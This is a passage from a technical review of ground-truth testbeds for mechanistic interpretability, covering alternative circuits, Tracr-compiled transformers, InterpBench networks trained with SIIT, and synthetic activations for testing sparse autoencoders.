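### When several circuits fit

All these scores treat the key as the only right answer, but *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* found that several circuits can fit the same behaviour. Its main example is a network with two hidden layers of three neurons that computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The researchers ran each possible circuit with the rest of the network removed and found 85 that made no errors. They labelled the neurons in these circuits with logic gates that fitted their activations. On average, each circuit had 535.8 consistent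 sets of labels.

For example, suppose a neuron's activation is 0 when both inputs are 0, 1 when only one of them is 1, and 2 when both are. These recorded activations fit both the labels OR and AND, because the neuron computes OR if the threshold for "on" is 0.5 and AND if it is 1.5.

The researchers also started from algorithms and looked for places in the network that implemented them, accepting only mappings with a perfect IIA. XOR can be computed in many ways, such as "A or B, but not both" or "A without B, or B without A". They tried only two candidate algorithms and found 159 perfect mappings, with some for each. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings rose from 8 to 3,700. Training a network to compute several gates at once reduced these numbers, but only up to four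 gates.

Some of these alternatives are trivial, because if a connection has no effect, adding it to a perfect circuit gives another perfect circuit. Even preferring the simplest explanation left more than one. The networks were tiny, but the researchers also found 3,209 valid circuits in the last layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for alternative circuits for the task with two names. After finding one circuit, they searched again with a penalty for reusing its edges. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each produced the right name every time when all other edges were set to zero. They shared only 96 edges, or 4.1 per cent of the distinct edges in the two circuits. Chen and colleagues conclude that a circuit is one of many valid realisations of a task,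 not its only mechanism.

It is less clear that GPT-2 normally uses all these circuits. The search selects edges that work well when everything else is set to zero, which never happens in ordinary use, so it may build a working subnetwork from parts that do something else in the full model. Either way, the result undermines the inference from "this circuit can do the task" to "this is how the model does it".

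Yavuz found alternatives on a smaller scale by testing all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons. The neurons had been chosen because changing them made a model answer a two-step question with the intermediate step. In 17 of the 28 cases where changing all 12 had this effect, changing either of two non-overlapping subsets was enough to produce it.

### Apparent agreement between circuits

When the true circuit is unknown, researchers often compare two extracted circuits with each other, usually by dividing the number of components they share by the number that appear in either. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (Sheng and Fu, 2026) shows how misleading this can be. Sheng and Fu trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The proofs followed fixed rules while names and irrelevant premises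 varied at random, so the researchers knew the structure of each task but not the circuit.

Sheng and Fu compared an ordinary model with one in which training had held 75 per cent of the weights at zero. The top ten attention heads in the two models' circuits had an overlap of 0.666, but this was weak evidence of a shared mechanism because many heads had tied scores and the software broke the ties by head number, which gave the same order in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028. For groups of connections, the overlap was 0.163, against 0.155 for a random baseline.

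Other claims about the same models held up better. Proofs that combined two rules relied partly on components outside the circuits for the separate rules. In the sparse model, removing these components lowered accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5 per cent to between 29.5 and 94 per cent, depending on the task. Accuracy on the single-rule proofs stayed at 99.5 per cent or more. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers who claim overlap also report the extraction rule, the threshold, how they treated ties and a random baseline.

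A random baseline matters because even a low overlap can be higher than chance. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied defensible analytic choices for one model and one task. Instability, its measure of how much the resulting circuits differed, was 0.27, compared with 0.42 for random circuits of the same size. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026), however, the choice of method affected the circuit more than the choice of task did. Two attribution methods produced circuits for the same task with an overlap of only 0.23, while one method's circuits for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

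### What an answer key can decide

When the design leaves no alternative, the known circuit determines whether an edge belongs in the recovered one. In the compiled model that counts x's, the first attention layer and the second block of neurons do nothing, so a reported edge through either is wrong under any ablation. In the ten-edge graph, B→O is the circuit's only route to the output, so a method that leaves it out has missed an essential edge.

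Scores are harder to interpret when the known circuit has redundant paths. Suppose head A in that graph just copies the input, and head B needs only one copy. Then I→B→O and I→A→B→O each reproduce the behaviour alone. The answer key lists all four edges, so a method that reports only the shorter path has a true positive rate of 0.5, even though its circuit works perfectly. That score is fair if the goal is to find everything the designer built, but not if the goal is to find a sufficient mechanism.

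The same can happen with features. If two true features always occur together at equal strength, the activations contain only their sum, and no method that uses only the activations can separate them. If the features are perpendicular, a latent along their sum has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each. That score looks mediocre even though the latent describes the data as well as the known features do.

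A tester can avoid some unfair verdicts by deriving the answer key with the same ablation the method uses, and by running a "wrong" circuit on its own before rejecting it. Chen and colleagues object more fundamentally that benchmarks built on compiled or specially trained networks rest on the assumption that there is a single correct explanation. For InterpBench, that assumption is reasonable at the level of whole components, because its training penalised any influence from outside the circuit. A high score therefore shows only that a method can find the circuit in a network trained to have just one, which GPT-2 was not.

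## Transformers compiled from human-written programs

Researchers can fully know how a neural network works by writing the mechanism first and building the network from it. Tracr, the main tool for this, calculates the weights from a RASP program, without training.

### A language that matches the layers

A transformer's attention layers move information between positions, and its feed-forward layers, or MLPs (multilayer perceptrons), transform the numbers at each position separately. *Thinking Like Transformers* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2021) introduced RASP, a small programming language with operations designed to match these two kinds of layer.

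A RASP program starts with two sequences, the input tokens and their indices, which number the positions from 0. Elementwise operations, which correspond to an MLP, compute a new value at each position from the values already there. On the input "xacx", for example, the operation `tokens == "x"` gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The other two main operations, `select` and `aggregate`, together correspond to an attention head. `select` records which pairs of positions meet a condition, and `aggregate` gives each position the average of some value over the positions selected for it. RASP has no loops whose length depends on the input, because an ordinary transformer has a fixed number of layers.

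Weiss and colleagues' compiler worked out only how many layers and heads a program needs and where each head should attend. They still had to train the network. In one case, they penalised errors in both the outputs and the attention patterns, and the network reached 99.9 per cent accuracy with patterns that resembled the program's.

### From three lines of code to weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, replaced the training with a compiler that produces the weights directly. Their main example is the program behind the compiled transformer that Miller and colleagues examined, which gives the fraction of x's so far at each position:

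```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The compiler first turns the program into a graph in which `tokens` feeds `is_x`, and `is_x` and `indices` feed `frac_prevs`. It then lists the values each variable can take, which is possible because the vocabulary and maximum input length are fixed.

Each variable gets its own part of the residual stream, the channel of numbers that every layer reads from and adds to. A categorical variable, such as the token, has one dimension for each possible value, with a 1 in the dimension for the current value and 0 in the rest. A numerical variable has a single dimension that holds its value. The parts are perpendicular to each other, and Tracr reserves each one for its variable throughout the network. In the example model, 12 of the 14 dimensions hold the input, including one that is always 1,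 and the other two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`.

| | x | a | c | x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimensions equal to 1 | token x, position 0, constant | token a, position 1, constant | token c, position 2, constant | token x, position 3, constant |
| `is_x`, after the first MLP | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| `frac_prevs`, after the second attention layer | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

Tracr translates each operation separately. The MLP for `is_x` is a lookup table. Two non-zero weights are enough to implement it, one from the "token x" dimension to a neuron and one from that neuron to the `is_x` dimension.

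The attention head needs two matrices. The first, W_QK, gives every pair of positions a score, and softmax turns the scores into attention weights proportional to e^score. Tracr enters a 1 for every pair in which the second position is no later than the first, which makes ten entries for four positions. It also enters ½ for a required marker at the start of the input, so that a head has somewhere to attend when the program selects nothing. It then multiplies all the entries by 100. From the "a", the scores are therefore 50 for the marker, 100 for the first "x", 100 for the "a" itself and 0 for the two later tokens. Softmax gives the first "x" and the "a" half the attention each, and the marker gets about 10⁻²².

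The second matrix, W_OV, determines what the head copies. It needs one non-zero entry, from `is_x` to `frac_prevs`. At the "a", the head writes ½ × 1 + ½ × 0 = ½.

Each of these matrices has 14 × 14 = 196 entries. The four-token input uses 11 of them in W_QK and one in W_OV, though a model that accepts longer inputs needs more in W_QK.

The compiler then assigns the pieces to layers. Attention layers and MLPs must alternate, starting with attention, so the model consists of an idle attention layer, the MLP for `is_x`, the head for `frac_prevs` and an idle MLP. Tracr splits the head's matrices into the query, key, value and output matrices of a standard decoder-only transformer, the type that includes GPT-2. It leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step found in most language models. By default, it lets heads attend to later positions, so the program has to select the earlier positions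 itself.

### Forcing the variables to overlap

Reserving separate dimensions for every variable is wasteful and rules out superposition. Lindner and colleagues therefore tried to squeeze the residual stream into fewer dimensions. They trained a single matrix that every layer used to read from and write to the smaller stream, and froze all other weights. The training minimised

output error + Σ over layers (original layer output − compressed layer output)²

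The model that computes the fraction of x's worked about as well after it was compressed from 14 dimensions to 6. Lindner and colleagues could see what the compression had done because they knew what each original dimension meant. In a version with 8 dimensions, the variables that mattered to the task mostly kept separate dimensions, while the tokens "a", "b" and "c" disappeared. The position dimensions overlapped, as the superposition hypothesis predicts for features that never occur together. "Token x" and `is_x` also overlapped, apparently because they carry nearly the same information. Principal component analysis, a standard compression method that keeps the directions in which the data varies most, did not pick out the task variables.

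The result was less reassuring for a second model, which sorts numbers by working out each number's target position and then moving the number there. After compression, the model still sorted almost perfectly, but the cosine similarity between its layer outputs and those of the original averaged only about 0.8. The original had a separate dimension for each possible target position, whereas the compressed model seemed to store the position as a single number. The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though training had penalised departures from the original at every layer.

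### The first tests of circuit discovery

Conmy and colleagues used two compiled models to test ACDC, their automatic search for circuits. ACDC works backwards from the output, removing each component's incoming edges one at a time. It permanently discards an edge if removing it increases the difference from the full model's output by less than a chosen threshold. One test model had a 10-edge circuit that computed the fraction of x's, and the other had a 15-edge circuit that reversed a list.

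When ACDC set the removed activations to zero, it recovered both circuits perfectly. It also recovered them perfectly at the level of single neurons, and the circuit for the fraction of x's included no neuron that the program doesn't use. Two older methods, adapted from work on pruning and probing, had areas under the ROC curve between 0.58 and 0.83.

The results were very different when ACDC replaced activations with those from another input. Conmy and colleagues also ran both versions on language models, with the circuits from earlier work as the reference:

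| Circuit | ACDC with replacement | ACDC with zeros |
|---|---|---|
| Fraction of x's (compiled) | 0.68 | 1.00 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| Repeated name, GPT-2 small | 0.87 | 0.54 |
| Choosing a later year, GPT-2 small | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Completing Python documentation, small language model | 0.98 | 0.91 |

Setting activations to zero worked better on both compiled models and worse on all three trained ones. The comparison is imperfect because the reference circuits for the trained models may be wrong and the searches on compiled models used a different measure of error. Some of the low scores in the first column also come from the mismatched answer key that Miller and colleagues later identified. Still, someone who chose an ablation method using only the compiled models would have picked the one that did worse on GPT-2.

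### More programs and bigger ones

Two circuits are a small test set, and RASP programs are slow to write. Thurnherr and Scheurer asked language models to write them for TracrBench, a collection of 121 programs and their compiled transformers. Each program had to run without errors, give the right output on 1,000 inputs, pass Tracr's validator and compile. The compiled transformer had to give the same outputs as the program on those 1,000 inputs.

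GPT-4-turbo correctly wrote 57 of 101 test programs in RASP, with 20 worked examples in its prompt and up to five attempts at each program. It succeeded on 96 per cent when asked to write the same algorithms in Python. In RASP, it succeeded mostly on easy programs, and its score fell to 0.29 out of 1 when programs were weighted by their number of RASP operations. Thurnherr and Scheurer wrote the missing programs by hand.

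Those rates are from 2024 and probably understate what current models can do. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (2026), researchers gave frontier language models a game's description and source code and had them write the weights of a network that plays it. One of these networks had 815 non-zero weights out of 20,486. *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models* (2026) also describes a way to produce networks without a special language or compiler.

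Tracr has trouble with large programs because its MLPs use full lookup tables. To check whether a five-letter string is one of 1,000 listed words, such a table needs an entry for each of the 26⁵ (about 11.9 million) possible strings. *ALTA* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2024) describes a compiler that needs only one rule for each listed word. The compiler also supports loops by running the same layer repeatedly. Its largest example translates commands such as "jump twice" into sequences of actions. The program's variables have more than 10⁶⁰ possible combinations of values, but the compiled MLP needs fewer than 2,000 hidden dimensions. The longest commands take up to 512 layers.

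One experiment by Shaw and colleagues bears on how realistic compiled models are, though they mention testing interpretability tools only as a possible future use. They wrote several programs that decide whether a sequence contains an even or odd number of ones. One goes through the sequence a position at a time and works at any length, while another counts all the ones in a single step. Transformers trained on the task in the ordinary way behaved like a version of the counting program limited to the training data. They could handle some longer sequences, but not sequences with more ones than they had seen in training. The step-by-step program needs 7 rules and the limited counting program needs 31, so training may not find the algorithm that looks simpler to a programmer.

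Other compilers add known parts to existing language models. *LM2 Compiling a Language Model into Another Model Weights* (2026) lists several that build a processor or a file system into versions of Qwen3.5, and presents one that adds a small trained network as extra layers. A known mechanism inside a trained model could be a harder and more realistic test of interpretability methods than a compiled transformer alone.

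### Testing descriptions in words

Some interpretability tools use a language model to describe what a neuron or other component does. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) tests these tools on more than 2,000 functions built to imitate such components. A tool can choose a function's inputs and see its outputs, but the functions have no internals to inspect. Some functions are formulas or operations on strings. Others respond to a concept such as road transport, or map countries to their capitals except in one region. Many include noise or behave differently on part of their range.

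The best tool, an agent based on GPT-4 that chose its own experiments, failed to describe 48 per cent of the functions adequately. It improved from 56 to 89 per cent on concepts when given a few relevant examples to start from. Without them, it tended to try common words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds only to spiders.

The agent's results depended heavily on the scoring method. On string functions, its code reproduced the outputs exactly in 23 per cent of cases. But when a second language model used the agent's description to pick the function's real behaviour from three candidates, it chose correctly 82 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent for guessing. A description can therefore be good enough to identify a function even when some of its details are wrong.

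The ground truth is also less exact for the functions about concepts and facts, because a language model, Vicuna-13B, simulates the component by following instructions. Its scores averaged 0.85 for related words and 0.08 for unrelated words, where perfect scores would be 1 and 0.

*Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) introduces a benchmark of 84 transformer circuits derived from Tracr programs. The RASP source code specifies the role of each of the benchmark's 163 components.

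### Which methods compiled models favour

Compiled models make some methods look better than they are. Each dimension of the residual stream has a single meaning, so a method that reads dimensions one by one will succeed, even though it would fail on a network with superposition. Lindner and colleagues suggest rotating the stream, which mixes the variables across dimensions without changing the computation. Reading single dimensions then no longer works, but the variables remain perpendicular.

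Compiled models are also easy tests for methods that search for circuits by removing edges. A compiled model performs one task, and the parts its program doesn't use do nothing. In GPT-2, by contrast, the 118 heads outside the repeated-name circuit perform other functions and may affect the output slightly. Setting activations to zero also disrupts a compiled model less, because zero is a normal value there and often means "absent".

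Compiled transformers put other methods at a disadvantage. Sparse autoencoders have no overlapping features to separate. Gradient-based methods, which estimate a component's importance from the effect of very small changes, can miss real connections. In the list-reversal program, for example, each position attends to exactly one other. That position has a score of 100, the marker has 50 and the rest have 0, so a small change in any score barely changes the attention. The gradient is therefore close to zero, even though the head depends entirely on those scores.

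Some interpretability methods can't be tested on transformers compiled from RASP programs, because these programs give one definite output, whereas many components of language models only make some words more or less likely.

Researchers disagree about what a failure on a compiled model means. Thurnherr and Scheurer argue that any method able to interpret trained transformers should also handle these simpler ones, so the models are suitable for testing methods but not for developing them. Lindner and colleagues call success on compiled models a "minimum bar", but they allow that a method might depend on properties that only trained networks have. The gradient problem supports their caution, because the extreme attention scores come from the compiler and not from the algorithm. The unusual properties of compiled models are less likely to explain a failure by an edge search like ACDC, which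 needs neither gradients nor superposition. If ACDC misses an edge that the program needs, and the ablation matches the answer key, the search is at fault.

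## Networks trained to follow a specified circuit

Tracr produces networks with fully known mechanisms, but they are very different from trained ones. Researchers can instead choose a circuit and train an ordinary network until it behaves like the circuit.

### Training on swapped activations

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021) introduced this technique as interchange intervention training (IIT) in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*. They wanted networks that generalise better and are easier to interpret, rather than testbeds. They tried IIT on an image task, on following written commands in a grid world and on identifying the logical relation between two sentences. In the image task, the network sees four handwritten digits in a grid, and the top-left digit determines which of the other three it must name. IIT gave better results on all three tasks than adding training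 data or extra training objectives based on the same causal models.

In IIT, the desired circuit is called the high-level model. Each training step makes the same swap in this model and in the network, and compares the results:

IIT loss = Σ over input pairs of Loss(high-level output after the swap, network output after the swap)

Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a tiny network that computes whether two inputs, p and q, are both true (1 rather than 0):

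h₁ = 0.45p + 0.05q

h₂ = 0.05p + 0.5q

answer "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1 > 0

The network gives the correct output for all four possible inputs. The high-level model has one variable for p, assigned to h₁, and one for q, assigned to h₂. Suppose the base is p = 0, q = 1, the source is p = 1, q = 0, and the swap replaces the variable for p. Both variables are now true, so the high-level model outputs "true". The network adds h₁ = 0.45 from the source and h₂ = 0.5 from the base to get 0.95, so it outputs "false".

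Six of the 32 possible swaps fail in this way, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 81.25 per cent. One training update on this case raises the weights 0.45 and 0.5 to about 0.50 and 0.55 and slightly adjusts the output weights and threshold. After this update, all 32 swaps give the right answer. No ordinary input produces h₁ = 0.45 together with h₂ = 0.5, so ordinary training would never have tested the network in this state.

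### Closing the gap in the training

If the IIT loss is zero, swapping any assigned variable has the same effect in the network as in the high-level model. But training never swaps the components that have no assigned variable, so they can still affect the output. Gupta and colleagues illustrate this with the 3x + 2 network. In the version described earlier, the output is the sum of a = 3x + 2, b = x and c = −x, and the circuit includes only a.

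Their remedy, strict interchange intervention training (SIIT), adds a third loss to the IIT loss and the usual loss for wrong answers. It swaps a component outside the circuit and penalises any departure from the correct answer for the base input. With x = 1 as the base and x = 4 as the source, the three losses are as follows:

| Loss | Component swapped | Required output | Network's output | Squared error |
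|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour loss | none | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| IIT loss | a | 14 | 14 | 0 |
| Strictness loss | b | 5 | 8 | 9 |

IIT would accept this network as it stands. SIIT keeps adjusting the weights until b and c no longer matter individually.

In a later account of the work by Gupta and colleagues, first author Rohan Gupta calls networks trained with plain IIT "leaky". Geiger and colleagues describe the result of their proof about zero loss as a "constructive abstraction", a term from the theory of causality. Gupta disagrees, arguing that this requires the two models to agree under interventions on the unassigned components as well. His counterexample, which he had the language model Claude write out, is a network with zero IIT loss whose output flips when one unassigned unit changes. The original proof holds for the swaps it considers, but those swaps are not enough to give a testbed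 reliable ground truth.

The team also tried blocking gradients outside the circuit and freezing the weights there, but neither worked as well. Gupta suspects that the unused components, which start with random weights, kept adding noise to the few dimensions that carried the signal. The strictness loss sharply reduced the activations of some of these components.

### The InterpBench models

InterpBench contains 86 transformers trained with SIIT. One performs the task with two names, and the other 85 follow circuits from Tracr programs. The published evaluation covers the two-name model and 16 of the Tracr-derived models. Gupta and colleagues added the other 69 later, 59 of them based on programs from TracrBench.

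For the main 16 networks, they gave each layer up to four attention heads so that some would lie outside the circuit, since Tracr usually needs only one or two. They assigned each head in the Tracr model to a randomly chosen head in the same layer, and each MLP to the MLP in that layer. They trained each network until it passed every swap in the validation data, both inside and outside the circuit.

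The two-name model has six layers with four heads each and follows a simplified, hand-written version of Wang and colleagues' circuit. One step finds the repeated name, the next passes it on, and the last raises the scores of all the other names. This version assigns each step to a whole layer, so the answer key doesn't identify individual heads.

Many of the tasks are very simple. Several of the added programs apply one function to each number separately, such as squaring it or checking whether it is prime, which a single MLP can do with a lookup table. About half of the main 16 appear to have a circuit with only one component, including the model that checks whether a word has an odd number of letters. Evan Anders, who later extended the benchmark with Garriga-Alonso, reviewed the models public at the time and judged that some tasks did not work as intended and that others were pure memorisation.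 He considered five of the models the most robust, including those that compute the fraction of x's and remove consecutive duplicates.

### Checking the answer key

Gupta and colleagues tested whether the trained networks keep to their circuits by measuring the node effect, the share of swaps that give a wrong answer. For numerical outputs, a difference of 0.05 or more counted as wrong. In most of the 16 models, swapping a component outside the circuit almost never changed the answer. The highest rate was 9 per cent, in the model that computes the fraction of x's. Swapping a component inside the circuit usually had a large effect, often changing the answer every time. In networks trained with plain IIT, several components outside the circuit also had large effects.

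The same check on GPT-2 small shows why a known circuit is useful. Gupta and colleagues used 10,000 sentences with two names and took Wang and colleagues' circuit as the reference. Swapping a component inside that circuit gave a wrong answer in 2.8 per cent of cases on average, compared with 0.9 per cent outside it, and some outside components mattered more than some inside. These averages exclude the first-layer MLP, which Wang and colleagues did not study; swapping it gave a wrong answer 99.9 per cent of the time.

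The InterpBench circuits also passed this check when components were replaced with averages, but not always when they were replaced with zeros. In eight of the 16 models, zeroing a component outside the circuit had no effect. In six others, it changed at most about 11 per cent of answers. The effect was much larger in the remaining two models, which compute numbers rather than categories. In the model that subtracts the fraction of closing brackets from the fraction of opening ones, zeroing one component outside the circuit changed every answer.

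The strictness loss allows this because it only penalises effects that vary with the input. Suppose the circuit computes 3x and an outside component always adds 2. Replacing that component's activation with its value on another input, or with its average, changes nothing, because the activation is always 2. Setting it to zero makes every output wrong by 2. In the InterpBench models, most of the outside components that had large effects when zeroed had small activations that barely varied, which fits this explanation. Gupta and colleagues could not account for a few others.

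Replacing all outside components with their averages at once gave a more worrying result. Accuracy on the tasks with categories ranged from 63 to 100 per cent. The model that computes the fraction of x's had no answers within 0.05 of the correct one, and only 84 per cent within 0.25, a large error for a number between 0 and 1. Gupta and colleagues point out that altering many components together can push any network into unfamiliar states. But averaging components that only ever add a constant should be harmless, even all together. Some of the outside components may therefore have effects that are too small to matter singly but add up, or may compensate for one another when only one is swapped.

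### How realistic the networks are

Gupta and colleagues offer two main pieces of evidence that SIIT networks resemble ordinary ones. One is a comparison of the weights in one MLP matrix across networks that compute the fraction of x's. The KL divergence between the SIIT network's weight distribution and that of an ordinarily trained network was 0.16, compared with 6.87 for the Tracr network. This is a weak test of realism, because shuffling all the weights in a matrix would destroy its function without changing their distribution.

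The other comparison is more relevant to circuit discovery. They ran ACDC, a search that removes edges one by one, on SIIT, Tracr and ordinarily trained networks at a range of thresholds. At each threshold, they replaced everything ACDC had rejected with averages and measured the remaining accuracy. If two networks respond similarly to the search, their accuracy should rise and fall at similar thresholds. Across five tasks, the correlation with ordinarily trained networks was 0.80 for SIIT networks and 0.57 for Tracr networks. ACDC also recovered edges at least as well from the Tracr networks as from the SIIT networks in all but five cases, so the SIIT networks are generally harder.

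Networks trained with plain IIT were slightly closer to ordinarily trained ones on both measures, with a divergence of 0.12 and a correlation of 0.86. Training the unused parts to have no effect on the output may make the networks less realistic, but Gupta and colleagues consider these differences too small to support a conclusion.

### Which search method recovers the circuits

Gupta and colleagues compared ACDC with four faster or more flexible searches on the main 16 models:

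- Subnetwork probing learns a mask over the network's nodes by gradient descent, with a penalty for every node it keeps.
- Edgewise subnetwork probing does the same with edges.
- Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effect of every edge at once. It multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the gradient, which is the rate at which the error would change if that activation moved slightly.
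- EAP with integrated gradients averages the gradient over several points between the original and replacement activations (ten in this comparison).

They scored each method by the area under the ROC curve for edges. For each pair of methods, they also reported an effect size, Â₁₂, which is the probability that a randomly chosen score from the first method is higher than one from the second, with ties counted as half. A value of 0.5 means no difference, and they treated values above 0.71 as large.

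| ACDC compared with | p-value | Effect size in ACDC's favour |
|---|---|---|
| Subnetwork probing on nodes | 0.0004 | 0.742 |
| Subnetwork probing on edges | 0.028 | 0.541 |
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.910 |
| EAP with integrated gradients | 0.099 | 0.555 |

ACDC clearly outperformed EAP and node-level subnetwork probing. In the earlier comparison by Conmy and colleagues, on a few circuits, ACDC and subnetwork probing had performed about equally. Part of the new gap may come from the scoring. A node mask can't exclude individual edges between the nodes it keeps, so the scoring counts all of those edges as reported.

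Gupta and colleagues also conclude that ACDC is substantially better than subnetwork probing on edges, but the effect size of 0.541 is below their own threshold of 0.56 for even a small effect. It is also surprising that such a small effect reached significance with 16 scores per method, because the unpaired test named in the paper would give a p-value of about 0.7. The published values look more like the output of a test that compares two methods task by task, which can detect a slight but consistent advantage.

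Adding integrated gradients to EAP raised its scores well above those of the plain version (p = 0.0006). The improved scores did not differ significantly from ACDC's, but 16 tasks are too few to show that the two methods are equally good. On the task about odd and even word lengths, every method except plain EAP beat ACDC, and Gupta and colleagues did not find out why.

### Very small gradients

The ranking may partly reflect how the networks were trained. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the networks, possibly because training had continued until they passed every swap. They suggest that this could explain the poor results of EAP and subnetwork probing, which both rely on gradients. ACDC makes each change and measures the result, so small gradients do not affect it.

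A simple calculation shows how a gradient can miss a large effect. Suppose a network chooses between two answers, and m is the margin by which it prefers the right one. The usual training loss is ln(1 + e^−m). At m = 10, the network is almost certain, and the loss falls by only 0.000045 for each unit of extra margin. Now suppose that replacing one edge's activation would move the margin from 10 to −10:

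actual increase in loss = ln(1 + e¹⁰) − ln(1 + e^−10) ≈ 10

estimate from the gradient at m = 10: 20 × 0.000045 ≈ 0.0009

The edge reverses the answer, but the estimate is nearly zero. Integrated gradients also uses the steep part of the curve around m = 0. The average slope between 10 and −10 is 0.5, which gives the correct value of 20 × 0.5 = 10.

Small gradients distort the ranking of edges only when they shrink some edges' scores more than others, for example because one attention head is saturated and another is not. Gupta and colleagues did not test this explanation by training less confident versions of the same networks. They note that other researchers had already found problems with plain EAP, so the training may not be the only cause.

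This uncertainty weakens one of their claims for the benchmark. They call it a worst-case test because, they argue, a method that can't recover accurate circuits from such small networks won't give faithful results on large language models. This argument, like the similar one about compiled models, fails if the method failed because of how the network was made. That may be what happened with EAP, since a language model often gives probability to several possible next words and so may have more informative gradients.

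### Several circuits in one network

Each InterpBench model performs only one task, so it has too few features to need superposition. Gupta and colleagues therefore did not test sparse autoencoders on the benchmark. They suggested training networks with many circuits, or assigning variables to subspaces of a component's activations instead of to whole heads and MLPs.

In *Crafting Polysemantic Transformer Benchmarks with Known Circuits* (2024), Evan Anders and Adrià Garriga-Alonso took up the first suggestion. They hoped to produce polysemantic neurons, which respond to unrelated things, by training a transformer on four tasks whose circuits share MLPs but use separate attention heads. The tasks are checking whether brackets balance, checking whether there are more opening than closing brackets, removing consecutive duplicates, and removing every repeated letter. An extra token at the start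 of each input identifies the task, and a spare attention head reads it.

Combining tasks made the swaps harder to define. If training swaps the task identifier from a bracket problem into a letter problem, the high-level model has to look for brackets in a string of letters. Anders and Garriga-Alonso replaced tokens that were invalid for the task with random valid ones. Random strings of brackets also make poor training data because nearly all of them are unbalanced. A network can score about 99 per cent by always answering "no", and few swaps would change the right answer. They built a dataset with many balanced strings, as well as strings that fail only one of the two conditions for balance, so that swapping the result of one condition would often change the right answer.

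They also changed SIIT. The original method swaps one unused component at a time, and Anders suspected that the others could act as backups. For example, two unused heads could carry the same signal, and a later MLP could ignore whichever head's output differed from the rest. The new version swaps each unused component with 50 per cent probability, so it often swaps several at once. It also adds the three losses into one, whereas the original updated the weights separately for each. Gupta and colleagues adopted both changes for the 69 later InterpBench models, most of which passed at least 99.9 per cent of swaps inside and outside the circuit.

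Anders and Garriga-Alonso ran out of time to check whether the shared MLPs contained polysemantic neurons, or to train sparse autoencoders on them. Anders also foresaw that if an autoencoder failed to find the expected features, it would be unclear whether the method was poor or SIIT had not produced the intended mechanism.

Gupta now doubts that the approach has a future. He writes that it took a long time to get working even on Tracr programs, that researchers would have to add superposition between components artificially, and that the number of possible interventions grows exponentially. A network the size of GPT-2 small, with 118 attention heads outside a circuit, has 2¹¹⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁵) combinations of unused heads to swap. Random sampling makes training possible but covers only a tiny fraction of them. He calls the work "completely useless" given how far AI systems have since advanced.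 That is too harsh on the benchmark, which showed that plain EAP is weak on these networks and that integrated gradients help, but his objection to scaling the training is sound.

A more recent testbed, *Sparse Transformer* (2026), gives up the specified circuit to work with natural language. Exactly K neurons fire in each pass through an MLP, and each adds its own fixed vector to the output. Sparse autoencoders are designed to recover this kind of sparse sum, so the network's own neurons can serve as the reference. These neurons scored 0.866 on an automated measure of interpretability, compared with 0.605 for an ordinary transformer with a similar training loss. The model has been used to compare sparse autoencoders with transcoders, which are similar networks trained to reproduce what an MLP does to its input. The tester knows which neurons were active and what each added to the output,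 but not what algorithm they carry out together.

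## Synthetic activations built from known features

The InterpBench models can't show whether a sparse autoencoder (SAE) separates overlapping features. Synthetic activations can, and researchers can make them without a network.

### How to build the data

Each artificial activation x is a weighted sum:

x = c₁f₁ + c₂f₂ + … + c_N f_N

Each f is a vector of length 1 in a space with fewer dimensions than there are features. Each c is the strength of one feature in this activation, and nearly all are zero. The designer chooses the directions, how often each feature occurs, which features occur together, and how strong they are, but the SAE receives only x.

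Lee Sharkey, Dan Braun and Beren Millidge ran an influential early test of this kind in Conjecture's *Taking features out of superposition with sparse autoencoders* (2022). They trained a single-layer autoencoder with an L1 penalty on the summed strengths of its active latents, which discourages it from using many. Contrary to some of their expectations, this simple method worked. To score it, they took each true feature's maximum cosine similarity to any learned feature, then averaged over the true features. A replication, *Conjecture's Sparse Coding in Toy Models*, notes that the method worked on simulated data but struggled on real models. Later researchers have tried to narrow that gap by giving synthetic features properties they expect real ones to have.

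### Properties that make recovery harder

Features can occur at unequal rates. SAE training minimises the average squared error, and leaving out a feature adds to that average in proportion to how often the feature occurs. If one feature occurs in one activation in 16, and another, equally strong, in one in 316,000, leaving out the first adds about 20,000 times as much error. Training therefore favours common features.

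Correlation causes a different problem. Suppose an SAE has one latent left for two perpendicular features, f₁ and f₂. Both are present in six activations, f₁ alone in four and f₂ alone in another four, all at strength 1. A latent along f₁ misses f₂ ten times, for a total squared error of 10. A latent halfway between f₁ and f₂ reproduces the six joint activations perfectly and has an error of 0.5 on each of the other eight, for a total of 4. Minimizing squared error therefore favors the mixture, which matches neither feature. If each feature still appeared ten times but never with the other, both latents would have an error of 10.

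Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, call this effect hedging. It requires correlated features and an SAE with fewer latents than there are true features, and it gets worse as the SAE gets narrower. They argue that both conditions almost certainly hold for language models.

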